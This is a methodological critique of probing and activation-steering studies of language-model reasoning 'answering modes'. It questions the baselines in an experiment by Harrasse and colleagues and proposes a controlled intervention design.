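Any probe for answering modes, like the probes for the commitment boundary, could succeed by recognizing easy questions. Suppose 90% of easy questions have stable answers and 90% of hard ones have changing answers. A probe that detects only difficulty would then identify the supposed mode correctly 90% of the time. But it would do no better than chance at distinguishing stable from changing traces of the same question.

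A probe can also use information that has no effect on the model's answer. For instance, the activations might represent one option as a common mistake, and the probe could learn to rule it out even if the model didn't use that information to choose its answer. A probe's failure also doesn't prove that the information is missing. The linear probe in *Reasoning Theater* found almost nothing at a single token, but the attention probe could predict most answers from the same model's activations.

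Changing the activations would show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. *Reasoning Theater* includes no such intervention, but Harrasse and colleagues tried one on the hidden states they studied. Every 20 tokens, they shifted a base model's activations towards the transitions typical of its reasoning version. They tested this on problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With these shifts, it solved between 22% and 60% of them at least once in eight new attempts, depending on the model and question set.

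They compare these figures with a baseline of zero, but the baseline is zero only because they chose problems the model had just failed. If the model had a 3% chance of solving each problem per attempt, it would solve about 22% of them in eight more attempts without any nudges. With an 11% chance, it would solve about 61%. The results might therefore be no better than retrying without nudges. To find out, they would have to give the unaltered model eight new attempts too, and run a third condition with random nudges of the same size.

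An answering mode is supposed to determine whether further reasoning can still change the answer. An intervention on the activations should therefore alter the effect of further reasoning while leaving the current answer probabilities the same. Pushing the activations towards option B may make the model answer B, but this shows only that the activations influence the answer.

An experimenter could take two reasoning traces for the same question and cut them where their answer distributions match. If a probe predicts that the answer will soon change in the first trace but not in the second, the experimenter could shift the first trace's activations towards those of the second, add the same piece of relevant evidence to the shifted and original versions, and sample a few hundred continuations from each. If the shifted version responded much less to the evidence, and random shifts of the same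 size had no such effect, the probe would have detected a state that controls whether reasoning can change the answer.
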